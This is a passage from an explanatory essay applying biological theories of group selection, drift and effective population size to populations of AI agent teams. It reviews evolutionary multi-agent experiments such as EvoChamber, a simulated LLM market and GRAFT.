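Suppose agents usually leave two copies, and working full-time adds 2.4 copies in the first team and 0.8 in the second. The checker's expected number is then 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 4. The first team accounts for 1.8 of those copies and the second for 0.2, and the other two would have existed anyway. This count is closer to what a biologist wants to know about a group, because the group no longer gets credit for success its members would have had without it.

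Fitting the model takes much more data than calculating the simple shares. If every agent split its time 75 to 25 between the same two teams, no calculation could separate the teams' effects. The estimates would also be misleading if the operator sent the best agents to the first team and the model didn't account for their quality. The model also still needs a list of teams before it can estimate their effects.

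### Replacing teams with partners

That list may be hard to draw up. Suppose ten teams of five form a chain, with each team sharing one agent with the next. Grouping all linked agents would produce a single team of 41, as happens on Godfrey-Smith's grid. An observer could instead assign each agent to the team where it does most of its work, but then a small change in workload could move an agent that splits its time 51 to 49 from one team to the other.

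For populations like the one on the grid, Godfrey-Smith suggests dropping the groups and instead treating each individual's neighbours as part of its environment. Altruism still has a clear meaning. An altruist does worse than a selfish individual with the same number of altruistic neighbours, and both types do better as that number rises. An observer of AI agents could likewise record whom each agent works with and how many copies it leaves, then check whether helpful agents are spreading. The observer could also record one-sided dependence, since a coder may depend heavily on a planner that hardly depends on the coder.

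The drawback is that teams no longer have a fitness. Some biologists try to recover a group effect with *contextual analysis*, a method that Damuth and Heisler introduced in the 1980s. It predicts each individual's fitness from its own trait and the average trait of those around it, and counts the contribution of that average as the group effect. Godfrey-Smith reads Okasha as holding that the method detects a kind of group selection even where individuals have only neighbours. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because individuals on the grid have neighbours but don't form groups.

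Thies and Watson (2019) point out in *Identifying causes of social evolution* that contextual analysis can also disagree with the Price equation. For the herds of deer that differ only by chance, the Price equation registers selection between herds, because herds with more fast deer survive better. Contextual analysis registers none, because a deer's companions don't affect its survival.

Other models keep the groups and let individuals join several. *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009) describes individuals who belong to sets, such as clubs or workplaces, and interact once for every set they share. In each interaction, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its partner, and a defector does not. Each individual's payoffs add up to a single fitness, so its success doesn't have to be divided among its sets. Others imitate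 successful individuals, usually copying both their behaviour and their memberships. An operator would do something similar by copying a successful agent and assigning the copy to the same teams.

When there are many sets and each individual belongs to only a few, cooperators can outnumber defectors if the benefit is large enough compared with the cost:

smallest sufficient benefit ÷ cost ≈ 1 + 2√(*K*/*M*)

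With 100 sets in total (*M* = 100), cooperation requires a benefit at least 1.2 times the cost if each individual belongs to one set (*K* = 1), and at least 1.4 times if each belongs to four (*K* = 4). Extra memberships make cooperation harder because defectors can more easily share a set with cooperators.

Overlapping membership makes groups harder to count, but it can help cooperation if cooperators are choosier about whom they help. In a population of 100 with ten sets, the required ratio is 2.17 when everyone has one membership and 3.13 when everyone has two. It falls to 1.42 if cooperators with two memberships help only those who share both.

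These results hold when selection is weak. Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak (2009) note in *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* that their general method, which covers set models, also requires all individuals to compete uniformly for reproduction. An operator who gives each team its own budget for copies would break that condition. The basic model also treats interactions as pairwise by default, as *Fixation dynamics on hypergraphs* points out, so it would not capture the success of a team that needs its planner, coder and checker all present.

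Sets in the model also have no offspring. A successful set grows by gaining members. In a later model, *Evolving synergetic interactions*, a set that "breaks up" expels one member and takes in another at random, so the number of sets never changes. The probability of this depends on how many members of each type the set has. Set models can therefore replace the first measure when teams overlap, but not the second.

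### Teams with many partial parents

Overlap causes a different problem for the second measure, which requires knowing which teams descend from which. Suppose a new team takes two agents from one team, one agent from each of two others, and its rules from a fourth. If all four get full credit, one new team counts as four offspring. Dividing the credit by agents would give the first three teams a half, a quarter and a quarter, while dividing it by rules would give all of it to the fourth.

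*Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) extends the Price equation to allow any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, with the ordinary equation as a special case. Once an observer has decided what counts as a link, they could therefore count fitness accurately even for teams with dozens of partial parents.

Counting fitness accurately doesn't make new teams resemble their parents, though. If a new team's trait is the average of that trait in several unrelated parents, the variance among new teams is half the original with two parents and a tenth with ten. That leaves little variation for selection to act on, as when groups form from a migrant pool. Animals with two parents largely avoid this loss because genes are inherited whole, and written rules can be too. Having several parents is therefore less of a problem for a team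 that inherits intact rules than for one that inherits a blend of its parents' habits.

Biologists have long argued about a similar case, the *holobiont*, a host together with its microbes. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from their diet, and a mother passes these bacteria to her offspring, so host and bacteria share a line of descent. The Hawaiian bobtail squid also depends on bacteria, which produce light, but it hatches without them and collects them from the sea. Every morning the squid expels most of its bacteria, and they mix with those from other squid. The combination of squid and bacteria therefore has no definite parents, even though the squid itself does.

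The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists holobionts among the possible *interactors*, things that interact with their environment as a cohesive whole in a way that affects which lineages leave more copies. Some critics reply that holobionts are not cohesive enough to qualify. Even if holobionts do qualify, an interactor need not reproduce. A squid and its bacteria may succeed or fail together without leaving a squid-and-bacteria pair as offspring.

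An AI team that borrows a checker from a common pool is more like the squid than the aphid. The team may win or lose work as a whole, but its offspring may not get the same checker. The rest of the team can still have a useful lineage if the checker matters little or if every checker in the pool is the same. But if the team's success depends on one particular checker, offspring without that checker lack what made the parent successful.

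### EvoChamber

EvoChamber, released in May 2026, has much more fluid membership than any of these examples. It starts with 20 identical agents, and for every task it assembles a new team of three that dissolves afterwards. In *EVOCHAMBER*, the *anchor* is the agent with the best record on that type of task. The *complement* is a skilled agent that differs from the anchor, preferably one that has done well with it before. The *scout* is usually an agent with little experience of the task. The anchor decides whether the three should vote, debate, criticise a draft or divide up the problem.

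Every ten tasks, the system edits the pool. It can clone agents with high recent rewards, merge near-duplicates, remove agents that have lagged for at least ten tasks in a row, and create specialists for tasks that no agent handles well. None of these changes copies or removes a team.

With a small language model, the system solved 63.9 per cent of a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the best rival method solved 48.4 per cent and a single agent 29.8 per cent. Its lead over the best rival was smaller on programming (75.7 against 70.8 per cent) and on a mixture of six tests (87.1 against 84.0). On that mixture, accuracy fell by 10.8 points when the researchers turned off the sharing of lessons between agents, and by 2.4 points when they picked teams at random. Turning off the editing of the pool, in which agents are copied and removed, lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points in any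 third of the run. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from agents learning from one another, and little came from editing the pool.

An observer could try to calculate first-kind fitness for these teams. Ten tasks provide 30 places in teams, and one agent may serve in up to ten teams between two edits. If an agent serves in ten teams and the system then clones it once, splitting the credit equally gives each team a tenth of a copy. This arithmetic is correct, but the result gives almost no information about any of the teams.

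It is also hard to tell which agents deserved to be copied, because all three team members get the same reward. EvoChamber updates an agent's skill rating by adding 30 per cent of the new reward to 70 per cent of the old rating. A scout rated 0.5 therefore rises to 0.65 after a fully successful task, whether it found the answer or contributed nothing. Cloning depends on average reward, so a weak agent could be copied because its teammates are strong. Changing partners often should reduce this error, but the system chooses partners by skill instead of at random. The paper leaves finer division of credit to future work.

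Even the number of copies is uncertain, because the paper describes "specialise" events in two ways. In one place it describes them as changing an agent's persona without adding to the pool, and in another as forking the agent. It reports 43 of these events in one run, all involving the same three agents.

No team has offspring under the second measure. Some things do carry over from one team to the next, including a score for how well each pair of agents has done together, which makes a successful pair more likely to meet again. This is closer to persistence than to reproduction, since the same two agents return. A clone gets its parent's memory but a new identity, and nothing in the design reunites the clones of a successful pair.

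The other is a shared record of the method each team used and how well it worked. Anchors consult similar past cases before they choose a method, so a successful one, such as debating, could become more common. This is the nearest thing in EvoChamber to inheritance between teams, and each choice may descend partly from many past cases. But anchors can choose only from the four methods the designers supplied, and a method's success counts towards its own fitness rather than that of any particular team.

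### When membership is too fluid

The first measure generally works better when teams share agents. Copies of agents are easy to divide among teams, and if the teams overlap too much to list, an observer can still study how partners affect one another. The second measure works when each team has a few parents, but not when teams leave no identifiable offspring to count.

The second measure needs no correction for overlap when an offspring team gets its organisation from a single parent. This is possible if each team has its own file of roles and rules, even when the older teams share all their agents. The first measure still requires someone to divide up the agents' copies.

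Whether teams are too fluid depends on how long agents stay together compared with how often operators copy them. *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* (Birch, 2019) proposes measuring how far a network consists of real, non-arbitrary groups and averaging the result over one generation. If an operator copies agents once a year, the number of copies an agent gets reflects its time in about 12 teams if it changes teams every month, but usually only one if it changes every three years.

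In Tarnita and colleagues' model, cooperators do best when individuals change sets at a moderate rate. They do badly if individuals almost never change sets, because everyone ends up in the same ones, and also if individuals change so often that no association lasts. With 100 sets and each individual belonging to one, the best rate is about five individuals changing sets per generation, regardless of population size.

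Membership is too fluid for either measure when teams dissolve before any copying happens and pass no organisation of their own to later teams. EvoChamber's teams last for one task, and the system edits its pool of agents every ten tasks. An observer can still measure its agents' fitness and track which ways of working become more common, but its teams are only the setting in which those agents succeed or fail.

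## How many competing collectives does selection need?

Teams with settled membership and clear parents may still be too few for selection to matter. If a company runs only three teams, the one that leaves the most offspring may simply have been lucky. Biologists call a chance change in how common different types are *drift*, or *group-level drift* when the types are kinds of collective.

### Better teams and lucky teams

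Suppose a company runs three teams and replaces them each generation with three copies, choosing at random which current team to copy each time. The same team can be picked more than once. If all three are equally likely to be picked, each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving no copies. If one team is 5 per cent more likely to be picked than either of the others, it still has a 28 per cent chance of leaving none.

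If no new types appear, one type eventually takes over the whole population, which geneticists call *fixation*. When all types are equally good, a new type that starts as one team among *N* takes over with probability 1/*N*. When the new type leaves on average a fraction *s* more offspring than the others, the probability is approximately

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

This is the haploid version of a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In a haploid organism, each cell carries one copy of each gene, much as each team here has one design. The table gives the chance that a new type takes over when it starts with a single team.

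| Number of teams | 5% better (*s* = 0.05) | No different | 5% worse (*s* = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.001 | almost zero |

A better type that starts as one team is less likely to take over a larger population, because one team is a smaller share of it. Among 1,000 teams, the better type dies out nine times in ten, usually while it still has only a few copies. But its advantage over a worse type grows with the population. Among three teams, a better type is only 1.2 times as likely to take over as a worse one. Among 20 it is nearly seven times as likely, and among 1,000 the worse type has practically no chance.

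The number of teams needed depends on the size of the advantage. As a rough rule, selection begins to outweigh drift when the number of teams, *N*, exceeds 1/(2*s*), where *s* is the advantage. This threshold is ten teams for a 5 per cent advantage and 50 for a 1 per cent advantage. With a 20 per cent advantage, selection makes a clear difference even among three teams, where the new type's chance of taking over is 0.47, compared with 0.33 under drift alone.

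### The effective number of collectives

These figures assume that every team has a similar chance of leaving offspring. If a few teams leave most of the offspring for reasons unrelated to their quality, luck matters more than the number of teams suggests. Biologists allow for this with an *effective number*, the size of an idealised population in which chance would act as strongly as in the real one. For collectives it is roughly

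effective number = *N* / *V*

where *V* is the variance in the number of offspring per collective. When the company picks parents at random, *V* is close to 1 and the effective number is close to the actual one.

Suppose instead that 1,000 teams each have a saved template, and that users copy only the first 20 in alphabetical order, 50 times each. The average is still one offspring per team, but *V* is about 50, so the 1,000 teams behave like 20. If a few templates dominate in this way in every generation, though not always the same ones, a 5 per cent advantage makes a new team's type 2.3 times as likely to take over as it would be without one. With randomly picked parents, the same advantage makes takeover 2.2 times as likely among 20 teams and 95 times as likely among 1,000.

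The variance should leave out any success that the trait under study causes, since that part is selection. If users copied the 20 templates because they worked best, the same unequal numbers of offspring would be evidence of strong selection.

In the laboratory bacterial mats, copies of one line sometimes replaced the other seven in its group. *V* was then 7, so the effective number was about one. Everything the surviving line carried spread through the group, whether or not it was useful.

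A small effective number is a different problem from low variety. If 1,000 teams run the same model with the same instructions, roles and rules, their effective number can be 1,000, but selection has no inherited differences to act on. Three teams with very different designs have plenty of variety, but chance largely decides which design spreads unless one is much better. More varied designs would help in the first case, and more teams in the second. But drift reduces variety over time, so a population with a small effective number tends to end up with both problems.

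The relevant number also depends on whether members or whole collectives reproduce. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, model collectives whose members reproduce one by one. Random sampling then removes a fraction 1/*M* of the variation per generation, where *M* is the total number of members across all collectives. For 20 teams of 50 agents, random sampling would remove about 2 per cent of the differences between teams in 20 generations if an operator copies agents independently and leaves each copy in its parent's team. If the operator instead copies and deletes whole teams at random, the loss is about 64 per cent.

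First-kind selection may work with fewer collectives than second-kind selection, because luck averages out across a team's many members. It does not average out if the team's agents succeed or fail together.

### Fisher on species

Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, doubted that selection among species could have much effect. In the 1958 edition of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, he argued that the number of closely related species competing with one another is small compared with the number of individuals in a species, and that a species lasts vastly longer than an individual (quoted in Asher 2025, *Ronald Fisher and group selection*).

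Drift is strong among species because there are few of them, and selection among them is slow because each species lasts a long time. If a species lasts a million years and its members live for one year, selection among the members has a million rounds for each round among species. Even a large number of species would not make selection among them faster.

Fisher allowed one possible exception, sexual reproduction itself. An asexual female uses no resources on producing males, so asexual reproduction should often win in the short run. But Asher points out that asexual species are mostly scattered within larger sexual branches of the tree of life, and that asexual populations are more vulnerable to parasites and harmful mutations. We would expect this pattern if asexual species arose repeatedly and then died out early.

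Fisher's argument is strongest against small advantages and against complex traits that need many rounds of selection. It is weaker where one type of species has a much lower risk of extinction, as with the wide-ranging bivalves. It also applies less to collectives that are more numerous and shorter-lived than species, such as hives. In a 1912 essay, Fisher had credited competition between hives with perfecting the instincts of worker insects.

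### Clans in New Guinea

Fisher thought that selection among whole human groups would also take an immense amount of time. In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographic records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often such groups disappear. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans died out per 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 per cent. The figure was 18 per cent among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10 per cent.

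A simple calculation shows how fast selection could spread a useful custom at these rates. It assumes that only clans without the custom die out, and that surviving clans of both kinds split to replace them. If clans without the custom die out at the median rate, it takes about 600 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans, compared with about 6,800 years at the lowest rate and 290 at the highest. It would spread more slowly if clans with the custom sometimes died out too.

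These are rates of turnover, not selection. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, note that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs helped clans survive. If the losing clans were just unlucky, the turnover would produce drift.

Most members of a defeated clan also survived and joined other clans. Richerson and colleagues argue that this rules out selection on genetic differences between clans, because the refugees carried their genes into the successful groups. Cultural differences could last longer if newcomers adopted local customs or faced punishment for breaking them. An AI team that takes in agents from a failed team faces a similar risk, because the agents may keep their old instructions instead of following the new team's rules.

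Turchin adds that the size of the competing groups matters. In New Guinea, competition was intense among clans that spoke the same language. They fought one another, and new clans quickly replaced old ones. But the island still has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that whole language groups rarely displaced one another.

### Group size, group number and cooperation

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) derives a mathematical condition relating the number of groups to the benefit that cooperation requires. The model has *m* groups of up to *n* individuals. A cooperator gives up *c* to give another member of its group a benefit *b*. Offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it occasionally splits in two, and another group, picked at random, dies out.

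If there are many groups, splits are rare and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperation when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Here "favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a newcomer that is no better or worse than the rest.

A cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group and then replace the other groups. Inside the group, a cooperator does worse than a defector by about *c*, which lowers its chance of taking over roughly in proportion to *nc*. A group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors by *b* − *c*, which raises its chance of replacing the others roughly in proportion to *m*(*b* − *c*). Cooperation gains overall if *m*(*b* − *c*) is greater than *nc*, which rearranges to the condition above.

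For selection to favor cooperation in groups of up to ten, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost if there are 20 groups, but only 1.01 times if there are 1,000. Larger groups make cooperation harder, and Takeuchi and colleagues find the same effect in their own model. In their earlier simulations of primitive cells, doubling the size of each collective helped cheats about as much as quadrupling the mutation rate.

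The condition counts all groups as competitors. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection, including Traulsen and Nowak's, let every group compete equally with every other. The New Guinea clans competed locally, and a clan typically died out after losing a war to a neighbour. If neighbouring groups descend from the same parent group, a successful group may mostly replace its own relatives. In a company with 1,000 AI teams in 100 separate departments, each contest may likewise involve only ten teams.

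The benefit of adding groups is also limited. In a model of individuals who return favours, *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* finds that cooperation increases with the number of groups but levels off, in line with the factor (*M* − 1)/*M*, where *M* here is the number of groups. The factor is 0.5 for two groups, 0.95 for 20 and 0.999 for 1,000, so most of the gain comes from the first 20.

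Some models remove drift altogether. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2022) starts with a finite number of groups, each of which can copy itself and replace another group picked at random. It then lets the number and size of the groups grow without limit, which turns the random process into a deterministic equation. In that equation, cooperation persists if competition between groups exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a poor guide to a population of 20 teams, where cooperative teams could disappear by chance.

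Even with infinitely many groups, selection may not reach the best arrangement. Suppose groups reproduce fastest when 80 per cent of their members cooperate. Cooney and Mori prove that the long-run average reproduction rate of groups in the population cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group, however strong the competition between groups. Defectors' advantage within each group keeps the population from settling at the best mixture.

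### Twenty agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an October 2026 experiment on evolving prompts, also shows what selection and chance can do in a small population of AI agents. Its 20 agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. The experiment had three conditions, each run ten times.

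Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that survivor's instructions with some variation, and started a new agent with the new instructions.

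The neutral control had no money. In each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly picked agents. Instructions still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but performance had no effect on which agents survived.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
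| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The agents had no information about the prices, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The changes came from which instructions survived and how the model rewrote them. Agents in the accuracy market ended up with instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while agents in the token market got ones such as "Silence is mandatory".

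Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though wrong answers carried no penalty. Agents that wrote out more of their working were right more often (the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82). Selection for short answers therefore removed the working that made answers correct.

Accuracy also rose in the control, by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant, but drift should push some runs up and others down, so a rise in the average may mean that the model tended to write fuller instructions whenever it changed them. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control, and significantly lower in the token market. Selection convincingly explains both differences, but it probably does not account for the whole rise from 37 to 94 per cent.

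In the control, random replacement alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages by chance in 25 rounds, leaving about 7. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate but left only 1.3 lineages on average, and in eight of its ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder.

Some of that extra loss could be due to luck. The experimenters ranked agents by average profit over all the rounds they had played, so an agent that did well early by chance could stay in the top five and leave several copies. Early luck had no such lasting effect in the control. This weakens the lineage counts as evidence of selection, but it would not explain why accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two markets.

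Because of this shared descent, the experimenters counted runs rather than agents. If all 20 agents in a run inherited a phrase that made their answers short, counting them separately would treat one event as 20 results. Each condition therefore has ten results, not 200. Accuracy rose in all ten runs of the accuracy market. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would move in the same direction in all ten about once in 500 experiments.

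Twenty agents were enough because some had an advantage over others that was far bigger than 5 per cent. In the accuracy market, an agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost an average of 215 units per round and would typically go bankrupt after about five rounds, while an agent that was always right gained 100 units per round.

### A market of teams

The experiment selected single agents, which never communicated or worked together. In a team version, the members of each team would work jointly and share one balance. When a team went bankrupt, the experimenters would replace it with an altered copy of one successful team, including its roles, rules and any shared memory. They would need to alter the roles and rules as well as the agents' own instructions, or teams could not inherit differences in organisation.

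Experimenters could also run a market that copied individual agents from successful teams and assigned the copies to new teams at random. If teams improved just as much in that market, the improvement would not depend on lineages of teams.

A stricter neutral control would reproduce the market's uneven profits. The experimenters could take the profit records from a market run, assign them to the control teams at random, and use them to decide which teams to remove and copy. A few teams would then leave many offspring, as in the market, but their success would be unrelated to their design. The control would have a similar effective number without any selection.

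Twenty teams of four contain 80 agents but are only 20 collectives. If the differences between teams were as large as those between agents in the market, ten runs per condition might again be enough. Detecting smaller differences would take many more. Suppose the experimenters put one team that was 5 per cent better into each population of 20 and waited for one type to take over. The better type would win 11 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a new team that was no better than the rest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 300 runs with the better team and 300 without it. If half the teams in each population were of the better type from the start, it would win 73 per cent of the time instead of 50, and about 70 runs of each kind would be enough.

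## Which kind of selection could act on AI agent teams?

An operator who copies whole teams gives those teams offspring, while an operator who copies single agents and assigns them to new teams does not. Four questions help to identify which kind of selection could act on a set of AI agents:

1. Does the operator score single agents or whole teams?
2. Does the operator copy single agents or whole teams?
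3. Does anyone break up the teams and re-form them each round?
4. Does a new team have an identifiable parent team?

| | Selection on single agents | First-kind selection | Second-kind selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Agents, whose teammates don't affect the score | Agents or teams, with teammates affecting the score | Teams |
| Copying | Agents | Agents | Teams, with their roles and rules |
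| Re-forming each round | Makes no difference | Common | No |
| Parent team | Not needed | Not needed | One or a few |

"Second-kind selection" here means that teams have lineages, so an observer can count offspring teams.

Selection on single agents becomes first-kind selection when teammates affect an agent's success. An operator can test whether they do by running the same agent with different teammates. *Multi-level selection in biology* (2013) proposes a similar distinction within first-kind selection, between selection that would happen without the groups and selection that happens because of them.

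An operator can score one thing and copy another, so scoring and copying need separate questions. Suppose that, working alone, a hasty agent closes 10 tasks a day and a careful agent closes 8. In a team, each hasty agent's mistakes reduce every teammate's output by one task a day.

| Team of four | Tasks per hasty agent | Tasks per careful agent | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hasty | 7 | – | 28 |
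| Two of each | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| All careful | – | 8 | **32** |

An operator who copies the agents that close the most tasks will spread hasty agents, because they always close more than their careful teammates, and the teams will end up closing 28 tasks. An operator who copies the best teams will end up with teams that close 32. If the operator scores teams but copies their members and shuffles the copies, careful agents will still spread, though probably more slowly. In this example, the scoring rule determines which agents spread, and the copying rule determines whether a team's way of organising work can spread with them.

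EvoChamber combines the two in this way, giving all three members of a team the same reward but cloning single agents. Simulations suggest that this combination can help cooperation. *When groups attract* (2026) compares three rules for choosing whom to imitate, and cooperation spreads most when group success guides individuals' choices.

### Hundreds of agents in temporary groups

Several experiments select single agents, as the simulated market did. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a donation game for ten generations. The better-scoring half survived each generation and advised new agents. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those on GPT-4o. *CoopEval* (2026) follows a population of models as it shifts towards the better performers, until some models disappear from it.

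Groups matter more in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The models wrote strategies for each attitude in advance and turned them into short programs, which then played the games.

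The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, players keep a unit of money or contribute it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, which collapses if too many players take too much.

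In each generation, the researchers drew groups of four, or of 64 in a separate experiment, until every assistant had played four games. Each user then compared payoffs with a random user from the whole population, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had a higher payoff. The bias was mild, since a lead of 0.1 on a payoff scale from zero to one raised the chance of copying from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Occasional random changes kept all the setups available.

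The table gives averages over 100 runs, taken from the last 100 of each run's 2,000 generations. Group payoff is on a scale from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group payoff, groups of 4 | Group payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
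| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The answers to the four questions point to first-kind selection. The researchers scored and copied the setups of individual users, but each user's payoff depended on the other members of its groups. The groups lasted for one game, and users could copy others they had never played with. A successful group therefore made its members' setups more common without leaving any offspring groups. The groups were environments in which users did well or badly, like the groups in Wilson's model of altruism.

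Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept the Collective attitude common in two of the games when groups were small. Small groups are more likely to contain only Collective users, who can then do very well together. If half of all users are Collective, 1 in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective, compared with about 1 in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

Their other results make this explanation less certain. Without selection, each attitude would average 50 per cent. The Collective attitude averaged less than that in the public goods game even in groups of four, so selection still worked against it. A contributor also loses more by helping in a larger group, getting back half of each unit contributed in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

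In the common resource game with groups of four, making selection four times as strong reduced the Collective share from 56 to about 11 per cent. Group payoff still rose slightly, from 91 to 94 per cent, because Gemini's Selfish strategies took over and did well in small groups. Small groups had better results, but the Collective attitude was not always the reason.

### Populations of team designs

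Second-kind selection needs a population in which whole teams are parents. Some search programs come close by keeping a population of designs, each specifying how a single agent or a team of agents should work. The most recent is GRAFT, which Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe as a search over complete agent programs.

GRAFT keeps five designs and scores each one on a fixed set of tasks. To choose a parent, it draws a few designs at random and takes the best. A language model combines two parents into a new design and adds its own changes. After two such attempts, the five best designs, old or new, survive to the next generation.

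When Qwen3.5-35B both designed and ran the programs, the winning designs averaged 82.0 per cent on six sets of test questions, 9.8 points more than the best rival method. Much of this lead came from one set of difficult calculations, where GRAFT scored 96.5 per cent and the rival scored 53.8. On the other five sets, GRAFT led by an average of 3.3 points.

These results don't measure how much selection contributed. Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran GRAFT with the same selection rules but without giving the language model examples of the parents' successes and failures. Accuracy on a set of mathematics questions in several languages dropped from 91.6 to 56.7 per cent, apparently because the examples had helped the model correct formatting errors in its answers. On a set of abstract puzzles, accuracy dropped only from 58.0 to 56.7 per cent. A neutral control, like the one for the simulated market,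 would help isolate the effect of selection.

Three other programs follow different rules:

| Program | Designs in the population | How it chooses parents | What it removes | Parents per new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 5 | Best of a few drawn at random | All but the top five | 2 |
| EvoFlow | 15 | Closest match to the current task | The worst in a set of similar designs | 3 |
| AgentBreeder | 7, growing to about 200 | Drawn from the best in each cluster of similar designs | Nothing | 1 or 2 |
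| EvoMAS | 3, growing to 22 or 34 | Suitability for the task, including past results | Nothing | 1 or 2 |

In *EvoFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a design's success mainly affects how long it survives, because the program picks parents by comparing descriptions of the designs with the task. The paper reports an average of 82.6 per cent on six tests, compared with 78.4 for the best rival. Enlarging the population from five designs to 25 raised performance by 3.1 points but more than doubled the cost per question.

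Rosser and Foerster (2025) write that their program, AgentBreeder, "evolves the entire system as a unit". It added ten designs in each of 20 generations and scored them on both ability and safety. It doesn't remove any designs, so a design's success affects only how many offspring it has.

EvoMAS also adds successful designs without removing old ones. *EvoMAS* reports that its teams solved 63.8 per cent of tasks on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, while the best single agent using one of the same models solved 56.4 per cent.

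All four programs score whole designs, copy or combine them, and produce new designs with identifiable parents. When the designs are teams, this is the second kind of selection. EvoMAS's designs describe teams, but some of the other programs' designs describe a single agent. Group-Evolving Agents, by contrast, scores and stores its agents individually, despite its name.

### The same labels with another meaning

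Biologists' own labels can also be misleading when a program uses them. *cMLSGA* (Grudniewski and Sobey, 2021) describes a program that searches for solutions to mathematical problems with two or three competing goals. It divides 1,000 candidate solutions into eight collectives. At regular intervals, it deletes the collective with the worst score and refills it with copies of the best solutions from the others.

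The program uses MLS1 and MLS2 as names for scoring rules. Under MLS1, a collective's score combines the goals. Under MLS2, when there are two goals, the program scores individuals on one and collectives on the other. A third rule, MLS2R, swaps the two goals. Giving collectives different rules makes them explore different kinds of solution.

Biologists use the labels to distinguish counting offspring members from counting offspring collectives, but in cMLSGA the copying is the same under every label. A refilled collective can contain copies from all seven others, so it has no single parent. It keeps one feature of the deleted collective it replaces, the method for producing new solutions. Half the collectives always use one method and half the other, so a successful method cannot spread.

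By the four questions, cMLSGA is closest to first-kind selection under all three labels, though whole collectives can also die. The mix-up is understandable because biologists often describe second-kind selection as giving collectives their own fitness, which can sound like giving them a separate goal. The labels don't affect how well the program works. On one measure of quality, its most improved version beat both algorithms it combined on 67 of 100 test problems.

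### Switching, cloning and retiring

People who use AI agents at work can also cause selection, even if they do not think of it that way. The observations below come from simulations and tests of search programs. Claims about what each route would favour in real firms are inferences from what people copy.

| Route | What people copy | What it would favour (inferred) | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
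| Users switch models or prompts | Members | Agents that do well for their own user | Selfish setups became common among simulated users in groups of 64 |
| A firm clones a team template | Collectives | Roles and rules that score well together | Search programs found designs that outscored hand-made ones |
| A firm retires a team | Nothing | Teams that avoid closure | Some search programs delete weak designs, but they also add new ones |

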